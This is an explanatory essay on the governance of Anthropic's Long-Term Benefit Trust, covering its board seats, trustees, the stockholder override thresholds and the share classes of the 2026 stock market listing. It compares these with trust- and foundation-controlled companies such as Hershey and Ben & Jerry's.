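The Trust was to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. According to a definition quoted in the comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the deadline for the third seat was 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board found that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The Trust gained the right to a second seat in July 2024 and a third that November, so the board must have made that finding in about March 2024.

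The $6 billion trigger was cleverly designed. OpenAI's success had weakened its nonprofit board because employees had more to lose from a dispute. At Anthropic, raising money brought forward the date when the Trust could elect a majority of the board, without any further decision by the founders.

The trustees filled the seats slowly. They were due to elect their first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. The Trust had the right to elect three directors from November 2024, but more than a year later Kreps and Hastings were still its only choices on the board. The delays could have innocent reasons, since a good candidate may need months to sell shares in a competitor or leave another job.

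The board later grew to seven seats, four of them for the Trust. In 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now made up a majority. The other three were Kreps, Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. The Trust had met the four-year promise about a year early.

The Trust's directors soon lost that majority. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's certificate of incorporation. The board then had three Trust directors and three others: the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive gets an extra vote to break a tie unless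 he has a conflict of interest, so for more than four months the Amodeis and Razavi could outvote the Trust's directors on most questions. Dario Amodei would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but a 3–3 tie would still have left him in his job.

Earlier versions of the certificate also required the board to get approval from either the investors' director or 61% of all directors for certain matters listed in a private agreement. A Trust majority of three on the original five-member board would have been 60%, one percentage point short. Outsiders couldn't tell whether those matters were trivial or included dismissing the chief executive.

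### From AI safety to central banking

Two of the first five trustees had worked on the dangers of advanced technology. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, led health and poverty charities. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, which is part of the effective altruism movement. Many people in that movement have long worried about catastrophes from AI.

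Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the trustees still hadn't replaced either of them months later. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined later. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, had joined. Shah said the Trust needed people who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between countries. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July.

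Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), leaving the Trust with four members and one vacancy. Only Shah remained from the original five. Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four members had made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic's registration statement still put it first among the kinds of expertise the Trust was meant to have.

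A reasonable argument for the newer trustees is that confronting a chief executive may require standing and experience of crises more than technical knowledge, and Bernanke would be hard to ignore. But trustees who can't judge a safety claim themselves have to rely on others, and the Trust's directors in October 2026 came from film streaming, corporate finance and pharmaceuticals. The change in membership is weak evidence about the founders' beliefs because the trustees chose the new members, even if they consulted the company first.

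Cuéllar's move shows that banning trustees from owning shares doesn't remove every financial interest they could have in the company. A trustee who hoped for a well-paid job there would have a reason not to annoy its managers, though nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee.

### How stockholders could change the Trust

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers called a failsafe against the trustees' actions. The required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

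Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the figures in 2023. In 2024, AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, obtained the certificate from the State of Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could meet them in either of two ways.

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by group | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the Series A shares, and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the Series A shares, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
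| One combined vote | 75% of all votes, not counting Class T | 85% of all votes, not counting Class T |

The certificate partly confirms Anthropic's public account. The thresholds did rise over time, but until November 2025 they required only bare majorities of three groups, not the "sufficiently large supermajorities" Anthropic had described. Requiring three groups to agree is still much stricter than an ordinary vote. One of the groups, the Series A investors, was also likely to be sympathetic to the mission because it included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on existential risk.

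In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a paper's argument that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust, and called this power a "kill switch". Under the certificate's thresholds, investors would usually have needed the founders' help to do this. The separate votes always required the founders to agree. In the combined vote, founders holding 20% of the votes could have blocked the others from reaching 85%, but not 75%. The higher threshold therefore protected the Trust mainly from investors who acted against the founders' wishes.

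Amending the certificate to weaken the Trust also required 75% of the board, or four votes on a full board of five. Once three of the five were Trust directors, at least two of them would have had to agree. But while Kreps was the only Trust director, the other four could have supplied the votes without him. The trustees' delay in appointing directors therefore made the Trust easier to weaken, apart from any influence it lost over the business.

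Even these thresholds may not have been the failsafe that Anthropic described. AI Lab Watch reported that the certificate also seemed to bar the company from weakening the Trust's rights for as long as the Trust kept its Class T stock, but said this reading seemed crazy. In October 2026 loops found nothing in the latest certificate that would let other stockholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

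### Was the Trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published by AI Lab Watch in May 2024, criticized the Trust because stockholders could apparently override it, and nobody outside the company knew how large a majority they needed. If a few big investors such as Amazon and Google held much of the stock, they might reach the threshold easily. The threat of an override might be enough to keep trustees from doing anything stockholders disliked. The post also treated Anthropic's silence about the terms as evidence that they were weak, because a company with strong terms would have wanted to publicize them.

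One commenter replied that calling the Trust "powerless" was a huge overstatement, because nearly every institution has powers that others can limit. The commenter would have used the word only if investors could trivially override the Trust, such as with a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. Another commenter thought it fair to call OpenAI's board effectively powerless to remove Altman, whatever its legal powers.

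A third suggestion was that the Trust's terms might be strong, and that Anthropic was keeping quiet about them to avoid frightening investors. The post's author had never heard anyone at Anthropic say so, and recalled that the company sometimes boasted that the Trust was independent and that some investors disliked it.

Later evidence answers part of the original criticism. Non-voting shares don't count towards the thresholds, and Anthropic's registration statement describes the holders of its non-voting stock as mainly "strategic business partners", which fits Amazon and Google. After studying the certificate further, AI Lab Watch tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". It had also worried that stockholders could take over the Trust by using their right to enforce it, until an independent person explained that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees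 break the rules. So the silence about the terms was weak evidence that they were bad, at least for the terms in the certificate.

The enforcement clause is weak because those who can sue may have little reason to do so when the trustees neglect safety. One is the company, whose managers the trustees are supposed to check. The others are stockholders, who may be profiting from the neglect, though they do have a motive to sue if they think the trustees are sacrificing too much profit. The clause gives members of the public no way to act.

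Anthropic answered its critics by calling the Trust an experiment. The company wrote that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try", and that the gradual phase-in would let it correct mistakes. The lawyers similarly called the Trust a "modest experiment". A founder has good reason to want an exit from an untested design, but that doesn't explain why the terms of the exit had to stay secret. To learn from the experiment, outsiders would need to know the rules and hear when they change.

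The Trust's terms stayed secret almost until the listing. On 22 October 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, still described the Trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed the agreement with its registration statement. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among 33 exhibits to the filing. By then the company was changing the override rules for the listing.

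On the evidence up to October 2026, the Trust had real legal power but made little visible use of it. It appointed directors late, left seats empty, and is not known to have removed a director or stopped a launch. It may have done more in private, since Anthropic consulted the trustees about changes to its safety policy and sent them reports on new models before release.

### What the design cost the founders

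When the founders changed the charter in 2023, they accepted a plan that would give other people control of the board by 2027 at the latest. That would be a major sacrifice for anyone who wanted to keep the company, because a board they didn't elect could dismiss them. If some investors disliked the Trust, as Anthropic boasted, the founders may also have lost money or better terms. But the founders had left OpenAI because they thought it had become too commercial, and the people they most wanted to hire had probably noticed the same thing. The Trust would have attracted those recruits whether or not the founders feared a catastrophe. Because the plan was phased in, the founders could also expect to keep control of the board for several years while benefiting from the promise from the start.

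The founders could not cancel the Trust alone. The easiest known way to cancel it required the agreement of two other groups of stockholders. This makes the Trust much better evidence of the founders' beliefs than a public promise or a company policy would be.

The Trust is weaker on enforcement and openness. Those weaknesses matter more for judging how well it protected the public than for judging what the founders believed, because the founders knew what they had signed. An easy exit for them in the trust agreement would change that, and outsiders could not rule one out until October 2026.

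The founders also made this commitment before they had seen staff defeat a board like this. After November 2023, a cynical founder could have agreed to a powerful board while expecting the staff to defeat it. Earlier that year, that outcome was much less obvious, so Anthropic's founders probably took the risk of dismissal more seriously than a founder who copied them today would.

### If the founders had feared themselves

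Founders who mainly feared their own future judgement would have made the Trust more independent of themselves and the company. They could have asked an outside body, rather than the company's board, to choose the first trustees, and let the trustees pick successors without consulting the chief executive. They could also have barred trustees from working for Anthropic for some years after leaving the Trust.

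They would also have given trustees longer terms. One-year terms limit the damage a bad trustee can do, but they also make it easy to drop a troublesome one. The Federal Reserve, which Bernanke once chaired, gives its governors terms of up to 14 years so that politicians can't quickly replace them. Anthropic's trustees vote on each other's seats, which offers some protection, but the company's leaders can give their views every time a seat comes up.

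The failsafe shows the founders' own interests most clearly. Anthropic's founders made their own agreement a condition of the separate votes. Founders who distrusted their later selves would have excluded their shares from any vote to weaken the Trust, or required the consent of somebody with no stake in the company. Requiring their agreement protected the Trust well against investors who wanted to get rid of it while the founders still believed in it. It gave much less protection against founders and investors who had changed their minds together, and OpenAI's board lost to an alliance of a founder, his investors and his staff.

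There was a good reason not to make the Trust more binding, because a trustee whom nobody can overrule is dangerous if that trustee is wrong. The founders may have feared foolish trustees as well as greedy investors. They also accepted a board majority that could dismiss them, which founders with complete faith in themselves would normally avoid. The design fits people who worried most about investors and successors, and who doubted themselves somewhat but not enough to give up their say in how the Trust could end.

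## What did Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing change?

When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, its founders left the Trust with the right to elect four of the seven directors and took control of the other three seats. They also gave employees a vote that can decide who holds one of the Trust's four seats. The new public shareholders got a claim on the profits but almost no say in how the company is governed.

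The lack of real votes evidently didn't put many investors off, though they might have paid more for shares that had them. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives the final price as $83 a share, above the range of $70 to $78 the company had announced eight days earlier. The public offering came to about $81 billion, and Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) lists another $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. By 2026, the founders probably gave up little by insulating the company from its investors. They could not have counted on that in 2021, when they first wrote the Trust into an investment deal.

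### Five kinds of stock

Anthropic set out five classes of stock in its registration statement of 26 October. The final prospectus in November kept the same division of power between the founders, the public and the Trust.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share on general matters; 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
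| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Class F keeps its 50.1% no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns ordinary shareholders in its filing that their votes usually won't affect the result.

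The seven founders also vote their own Class A shares. Each has about 240 million, and together they hold roughly a seventh of all Class A stock, so with the Class F share they start with about 57% of the general vote. Without the Class F share, they would have about 3% of the vote if they gave away 80% of their stakes as pledged, and public shareholders would decide whether Dario and Daniela Amodei stayed on the board.

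Founder LLC belongs to the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, who decide its vote by majority. Ben Mann is not a member, although the company says it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). If the members can't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which would give public shareholders the deciding say. For example, if three founders backed a proposal, three opposed it and one abstained, and 70% of Class A votes were in favour, 70% of the Class F votes would count in favour too.

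### A launch that investors want

Suppose Anthropic has a model that would earn $20 billion. Public shareholders want the company to launch it, and the four Trust directors think it is unsafe.

The question has to reach the board first, and as Frazier told Stokel-Walker, Anthropic's prospectus doesn't explicitly require this. If the chief executive brings it to the board, the Trust's four directors can outvote the other three, but only if all four seats are filled. One was still empty when Anthropic filed its registration statement. With that seat empty, the vote would split 3–3, and Dario Amodei would break the tie if the rule described by loops survived the listing.

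If all four Trust directors are present and vote no, the shareholders could try to elect a friendlier board, but the founders outvote them on three seats and only the Trust can fill the other four. A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share on the market would have the same problem.

Shareholders with $2 million of stock could also sue, but they would probably lose if the directors had weighed the interests that public benefit corporation law requires them to balance. They would also struggle to claim surprise. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes Anthropic's warning that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests".

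Investors can still apply financial pressure by selling their shares, which makes employees poorer, or by refusing to buy more. Neither threat is very strong for now. Zinner reports that Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, while about $71 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months from the end of September. But those commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, and a company that keeps refusing profitable launches may struggle to pay.

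Suppliers might then have more influence than voters, much as Microsoft had influence over OpenAI in 2023 without a board seat. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google holds 13.4%, and none of those shares carry general votes. But Zinner points out that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. There is no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to press Anthropic about a model.

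Public investors acting alone would therefore probably lose this dispute. The Trust's directors would have a harder time if the founders also wanted the launch. Managers might go ahead without asking the board, and the directors would then have to decide whether to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, which would take all four of their votes.

### A director whom the Trust wants to replace

What happens if the Trust tries to replace a director whom the founders favour depends on which seat the director holds.

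The Trust can't remove anyone from the three seats that shareholders elect. Its directors could dismiss Dario Amodei from his job, but he would stay on the board for as long as Founder LLC chose to keep him there. The trustees can replace the directors in three of the Trust's own four seats, and the founders have no formal way to stop them.

The Trust's fourth seat is held by a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a TechCrunch report on the filing. If the Trust chooses someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote. In the final prospectus, Zinner also found an additional approval requirement for one of the Trust's seats. The registration statement's description of Class E stock, which gives employees a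 vote on limited matters, fits this account.

When the majority is four to three, one director can change who controls the board. If the designated director started voting with the founders' three directors, the founders would have a 4–3 majority. The trustees could try to replace that director, but if the nominating committee refused, the employees would vote. If they sided with the committee, the director would stay and the founders would keep their majority, even though the Trust formally elects most of the board. If they sided with the trustees, the director would leave, but the committee could also refuse the Trust's choice of successor and call another vote. The trustees could avoid the vote on removal by alleging misconduct, but they would need grounds, and the committee could still object to the replacement.

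Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and chair, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires a nominating committee of independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because the Trust chooses most of its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put her there. So a founder can legally help block the Trust's choice of director because the Trust has power over the board.

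Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the Trust. The rule about the designated seat partly supports this. With the employees' help, the founders' side can keep a director they like or reject one they don't. But the reported rule doesn't let them install someone the trustees never picked, and it gives them no control over the other three Trust seats. The trustees could protect themselves by choosing someone for the designated seat who was unlikely to change sides, provided the committee accepted that person.

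The employees might also help the Trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to get their way in 2023. If Anthropic's staff voted in favour of the trustees, a walkout would be much less likely, because they would have made the decision themselves. Many of them joined the company because they worried about AI, and a founder who had stopped worrying would have to persuade them. But they also own shares, so they stand to gain from the same launches as public investors. Most of them have also worked for the founders and have probably never met a trustee.

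### When the founders leave

According to Lichtenberg, Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in Founder LLC for 90 days. A majority of the remaining members directs the LLC's vote, so if only three were left, two of them, possibly the Amodeis, could control 50.1% of general votes.

The founders can also choose to end their control ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网, but it can continue past 2036 if they don't. Founders who expected their judgment to get worse with age could have written a fixed end date into the charter.

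Once Class F no longer exists, Class A shareholders will elect the three directors that the founders now choose, but not all at once. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, so on a board of seven, only two or three seats would come up in a typical year. KSL notes that companies once widely used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, and that large American companies have mostly switched to yearly elections, which make directors more responsive to shareholders. The Trust would still choose the majority of Anthropic's board, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company from then on.

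The Trust's share does not expire, and its trustees still elect one another and can serve any number of terms. They must notify the nominating committee before electing a new trustee, so a founder can object to the choice but not block it. This is probably the Trust's best protection against the founders. It becomes more important when the founders leave, because five people who choose their own colleagues would then hold the most powerful share in the company.

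Anthropic also planned for Class T to pass to someone who isn't bound by its mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". That would help only a little, because the law lets directors put profit first after considering the public benefit, and the new owner of Class T could elect a majority of directors who would do so.

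### How the Trust could end

The trust agreement was public by the time of the listing. According to 凤凰网, once the founders' control ends, holders of 85% of the ordinary shares could vote to end the Trust, or the trustees could give it up with the board's approval.

The 85% figure matches one of the ways to end the Trust under the earlier charter. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* described a second, in which the founders and two groups of early investors would each vote separately. The reported terms for the listed company don't include it, which would make it harder for a small alliance of insiders to end the Trust.

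In a listed company, investors would also struggle to reach the 85% needed to end the Trust, because many small shareholders never vote. If the rule counts all shares and a fifth go unvoted, the vote would fail even if every voter supported it. If the rule counts only votes cast, a determined campaign by large funds might succeed.

Morley and colleagues intended the stockholders' override as a safeguard against bad trustees, with a threshold that rose over time. The listing seems to have gone further than they proposed, because an override that needs nearly every shareholder to vote is barely usable. If the trustees became reckless or came under someone's influence, the board could not end the Trust without the trustees' consent.

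### What the founders stand to gain

At the offer price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. A founder who kept the pledge to give away 80% would have about $4 billion left, so a launch that raised the share price by 10% would make them about $400 million richer. Someone who already has $4 billion may not care very much about that gain, though.

The pledges do less to reduce a founder's motive to earn money to give away. The same launch would add $1.6 billion to what the founder could donate, and a founder who hopes to cure diseases with the money might find that more tempting than a bigger personal fortune. The pledges are also promises about the future. In the offering itself, the founders together sold 23.65 million shares, for an average of about $280 million per founder, or a little over 1% of what they owned.

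Class F makes the pledges much easier to keep. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. Dario Amodei already had an unusually small stake for a founder and chief executive, about 2% according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. A founder who has given away nearly all their shares has little to gain from a risky launch, much like a trustee. But they also lose little if the company does badly, and unlike a trustee they don't need colleagues to re-elect them every year.

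Anthropic also put about 847 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. If the company created those shares for the fund, it reduced the value of each founder's stake by about $1 billion, of which $800 million would have gone to charity anyway under the pledge. The fund therefore cost the founders a fairly small part of their personal wealth. Class N shares have no general votes, so the fund did not reduce the founders' control.

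### Whom did the founders bind?

On one reading, the founders used the best market in years to bind their investors more tightly and protect decisions that shareholders would dislike. Anthropic raised the vast sums it needed for computing without letting the buyers elect any directors, and the Trust kept its four seats. No founder controls the company alone, whereas SpaceX's listing the same year concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to The Jerusalem Post.

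On the other reading, the founders gained power over the body that was supposed to check them. Founder LLC now controls all three seats that the Trust does not, including one that preferred stockholders used to fill. The committee and the employee vote also seem to be new, since loops describes the earlier charter without mentioning any such condition on the Trust's seats.

Both readings are right, because the founders took power from investors and used some of it to limit the Trust. But investors lost more than the Trust did. They lost their last seat and any realistic chance of winning a vote. The Trust can still replace three directors at any time, and it will lose its majority only if its fourth director, the committee and the employees all side with the founders.

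Anthropic explained the founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may well be true, since they left OpenAI when they disliked its direction, and the seven have stayed together since. But the arrangement isn't self-binding, because it constrains everyone except the founders.

The Class F share is weak evidence of what its holders believe about risk, because nearly any founder would want one. If 95% of worried founders and 85% of unworried ones would have taken it, a 50% estimate that Anthropic's founders were worried should rise only to about 53%. Keeping the Trust is somewhat better evidence, because some investors reportedly disliked it and the founders could probably have found the votes to weaken it before the listing. But an unworried founder might still have kept it to avoid upsetting the staff and the press weeks before selling shares.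 If 80% of worried founders and 60% of unworried ones would have kept it, the same 50% estimate should rise to about 57%.

The condition on the designated seat, however, is evidence against the narrower claim that the founders wanted someone to restrain them personally. There are good reasons to want a check on five trustees whom nobody else can replace, but the founders could have given that check to the employees alone or to a committee of independent directors. Instead, they put one of themselves on the committee that decides whether to use it.

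## How have similar structures fared in companies outside AI?

Founders have been handing control of their companies to foundations and trusts for more than a century. Some of these arrangements have outlived their founders by several generations, so they can show what happens when people the founder never met are in charge.

A foundation-owned company is a business controlled by a foundation, which has a charter and a board but no owners. The foundation votes for the company's directors and spends its dividends on charity or puts them back into the business. Trustees can control a company in the same way. Many foundations own a minority of the company but control it through shares with extra votes. If a foundation owns a quarter of the shares at ten votes each and everyone else's shares carry one, the foundation has 77% of the votes.

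Foundation ownership of companies is common in Northern Europe, especially in Denmark, according to *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018). Danish foundations control the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. *Foundation-owned firms in Germany* (Hosseini-Görge, 2018) reports that the structure has also become more popular in Germany. American founders rarely use it, mainly because a 1969 tax law made it very hard for a private foundation to control a business.

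The German engineering company Bosch has perhaps the closest match to Anthropic's Class T stock. A charitable foundation owns more than 90% of Bosch but has no votes, while a separate industrial trust holds more than 90% of the votes and almost no claim on the profits.

### Do foundation-owned companies do well?

Economists might expect companies controlled by foundations to do badly. A foundation's board members can't keep the profits and often choose their own successors, so they have little to gain from making managers work hard.

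Danish foundation-owned companies have done about as well on average as companies owned by investors. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, tried to explain this by looking at "managerial distance", a measure of how separate a foundation's board is from the company it controls. Companies did better where the distance was greater. That is a reason to worry about OpenAI's overlapping boards. But poor performance could also reduce the distance, if foundations step in when a company is already in trouble.

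*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish foundation-owned companies with companies that had other kinds of owner. It found that the foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

The German results are less favorable. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* matched foundation-owned companies with similar family firms and found that the foundation-owned companies were more cautious about financing and somewhat weaker financially. Both groups hired and fired at about the same rates. Family firms may be harder to outperform than investor-owned ones, because families have both a long horizon and a strong interest in profit. Draheim and Franke (2017) suggest that other groups may have more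 influence over a company that has no owners in the usual sense. Employees are the obvious candidates. In 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit after the board fired Sam Altman as CEO, and he was reinstated within days.

It is hard to tell how much of the longer survival is due to the foundations, because founders usually give away companies that have already succeeded. Suppose half of all new companies fail in their first ten years, and a tenth of the remainder fail in each later decade. About 36% of companies then reach the age of 40. If founders give foundations only ten-year-old companies, about 73% of those companies will reach 40, even if the foundations have no effect on survival. Researchers can correct for this by comparing companies of the same age, but they can't easily correct for differences between founders who give their companies away and those who don't.

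Some of the stability is also by design. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, the working-paper version of the Danish study, points out that these foundations' charters oblige them to keep the company and help it survive, so a foundation that never sells may just be following its charter. The researchers' funding is another reason for some caution. In a 2019 *Corrigendum*, Thomsen and colleagues added that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped pay for the project.

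None of these studies measured whether the companies kept to their founders' purposes. A company can survive for a century and be profitable while abandoning what its founder cared about, so individual cases are more useful here.

### Hershey: the trustees who wanted to sell

Milton Hershey, the American chocolate maker, had no children. In 1909 he and his wife set up a trust to run a school for children in need, and he later gave it most of his fortune. By 2002 the trust held 31% of Hershey Foods' common stock and 77% of its votes, according to Fox News' *Trustees Contest Court Order Blocking Sale of Hershey Foods*.

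That July the trustees told the company's executives to look for a buyer. PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication, reported that Hershey stock made up 58% of the trust's $5.4 billion in assets. If the share price had halved, the school would have lost about $1.6 billion. Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for Hershey, while Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes jointly offered about $10.2 billion.

Many people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor that year, asked the local court that supervises trusts to intervene. The trust's lawyer argued that its duty was to the school. Fisher's deputy, Jerry Pappert, replied that it also had a duty to the public.

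According to the appeal court's decision, *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002), the lower court ordered the trustees on 19 August to explain why they should not disclose information about the sale and why there should not be a hearing on it, and Fisher filed a further petition four days later. The lower court then temporarily barred any sale, and the trustees abandoned the sale in September.

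The judge, Warren Morgan, wrote in October that the trustees were "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve", according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*. He ordered them to notify the attorney general promptly if they planned to sell control again. Pennsylvania changed its law that year to make it easier for attorneys general to object, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hershey Co losing money while preserving its trust* (2008). Trustees who want to sell must now prove in court that the deal serves the charity's best interests, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hershey Trust Pressured to Expedite Governance Changes* explains.

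The trust kept control of the company, but it is less clear that this helped the school. The law professor Robert Sitkoff told Fortune (2016) that money meant for needy children faced "needless risk" because so much of it was in one company. By then the endowment had grown to $12.1 billion, so the risk had paid off, though a more varied portfolio might have grown too. The state had also investigated the trust several times over its property deals and its board members' pay and perks, and keeping control of the company would not prevent such problems.

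Fisher had no shares and no board seat, yet he stopped a $12.5 billion sale in under two months, which shows how strong an outside enforcer can be. But he seems to have protected local jobs at least as much as the school. Attorneys general have voters to please, as California's did when he negotiated with OpenAI.

### Ben & Jerry's: a board that couldn't sue

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign on social issues. Unilever, a consumer goods multinational, bought it in 2000. Many entrepreneurs believe that the law forced the founders to sell, a claim that Page and Katz (2012) dispute. Like DeepMind's founders 14 years later, Cohen and Greenfield asked their buyer to accept limits on its power.

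The merger agreement, available as Law Insider's *Exhibit (2)(b)*, created a board of eleven. Seven "Class I" directors would choose their own successors. Meadowbrook Lane, an outside company, would choose two "Class M" directors, Unilever would choose only one, and the chief executive would take the last seat. Unilever had to elect the candidates that each class put forward, and could not remove a Class I director unless most of the other Class I directors asked it to.

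The board was primarily responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could block new products, changes to product standards and marketing that it reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever controlled the rest. It had the final say on the annual business plan and could hire and fire the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board.

Unilever's lawyer Ronald Soiefer was confident that the limits would last. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The Foundation, Ben & Jerry's charitable arm, is suing over the agreement, so its memorandum presents one side of the dispute.

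The arrangement worked fairly well for two decades. By the plaintiffs' account, the board prevented the closure of a Vermont factory and resisted cheaper ingredients. The arrangement started to break down in 2021, when the company decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever sold the Israeli rights to the brand, the directors sued, and the two sides settled in December 2022. In 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. Unilever denied censoring the company.

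In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days, Magnum adopted new rules about who could serve on the Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year term limit that applied retroactively. Magnum could not simply dismiss the chair, Anuradha Mittal, but the term limit made her ineligible. By late January six of the eight directors had left, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

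Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports Magnum's allegation that Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". Mittal is suing for defamation. If the allegation is true, Magnum had a non-political reason to want a new chair, but that wouldn't explain why it needed a rule that also removed other directors.

On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit against Unilever and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the Class I directors and the Foundation had no right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue some missed payments. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger,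 2026) quotes the judge acknowledging that the board's authority over the mission was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue.

At first, two board members could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense, according to an April 2000 report (Food Online, 2000). They were probably the two Class M directors, since that class had two seats. If so, the founders gave the strongest right of enforcement to only two people, and most of the directors with authority over the mission didn't have it.

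Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the Foundation. A spokesperson said the appointments gave the company "the right governance as per the merger agreement" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen called the appointments improper.

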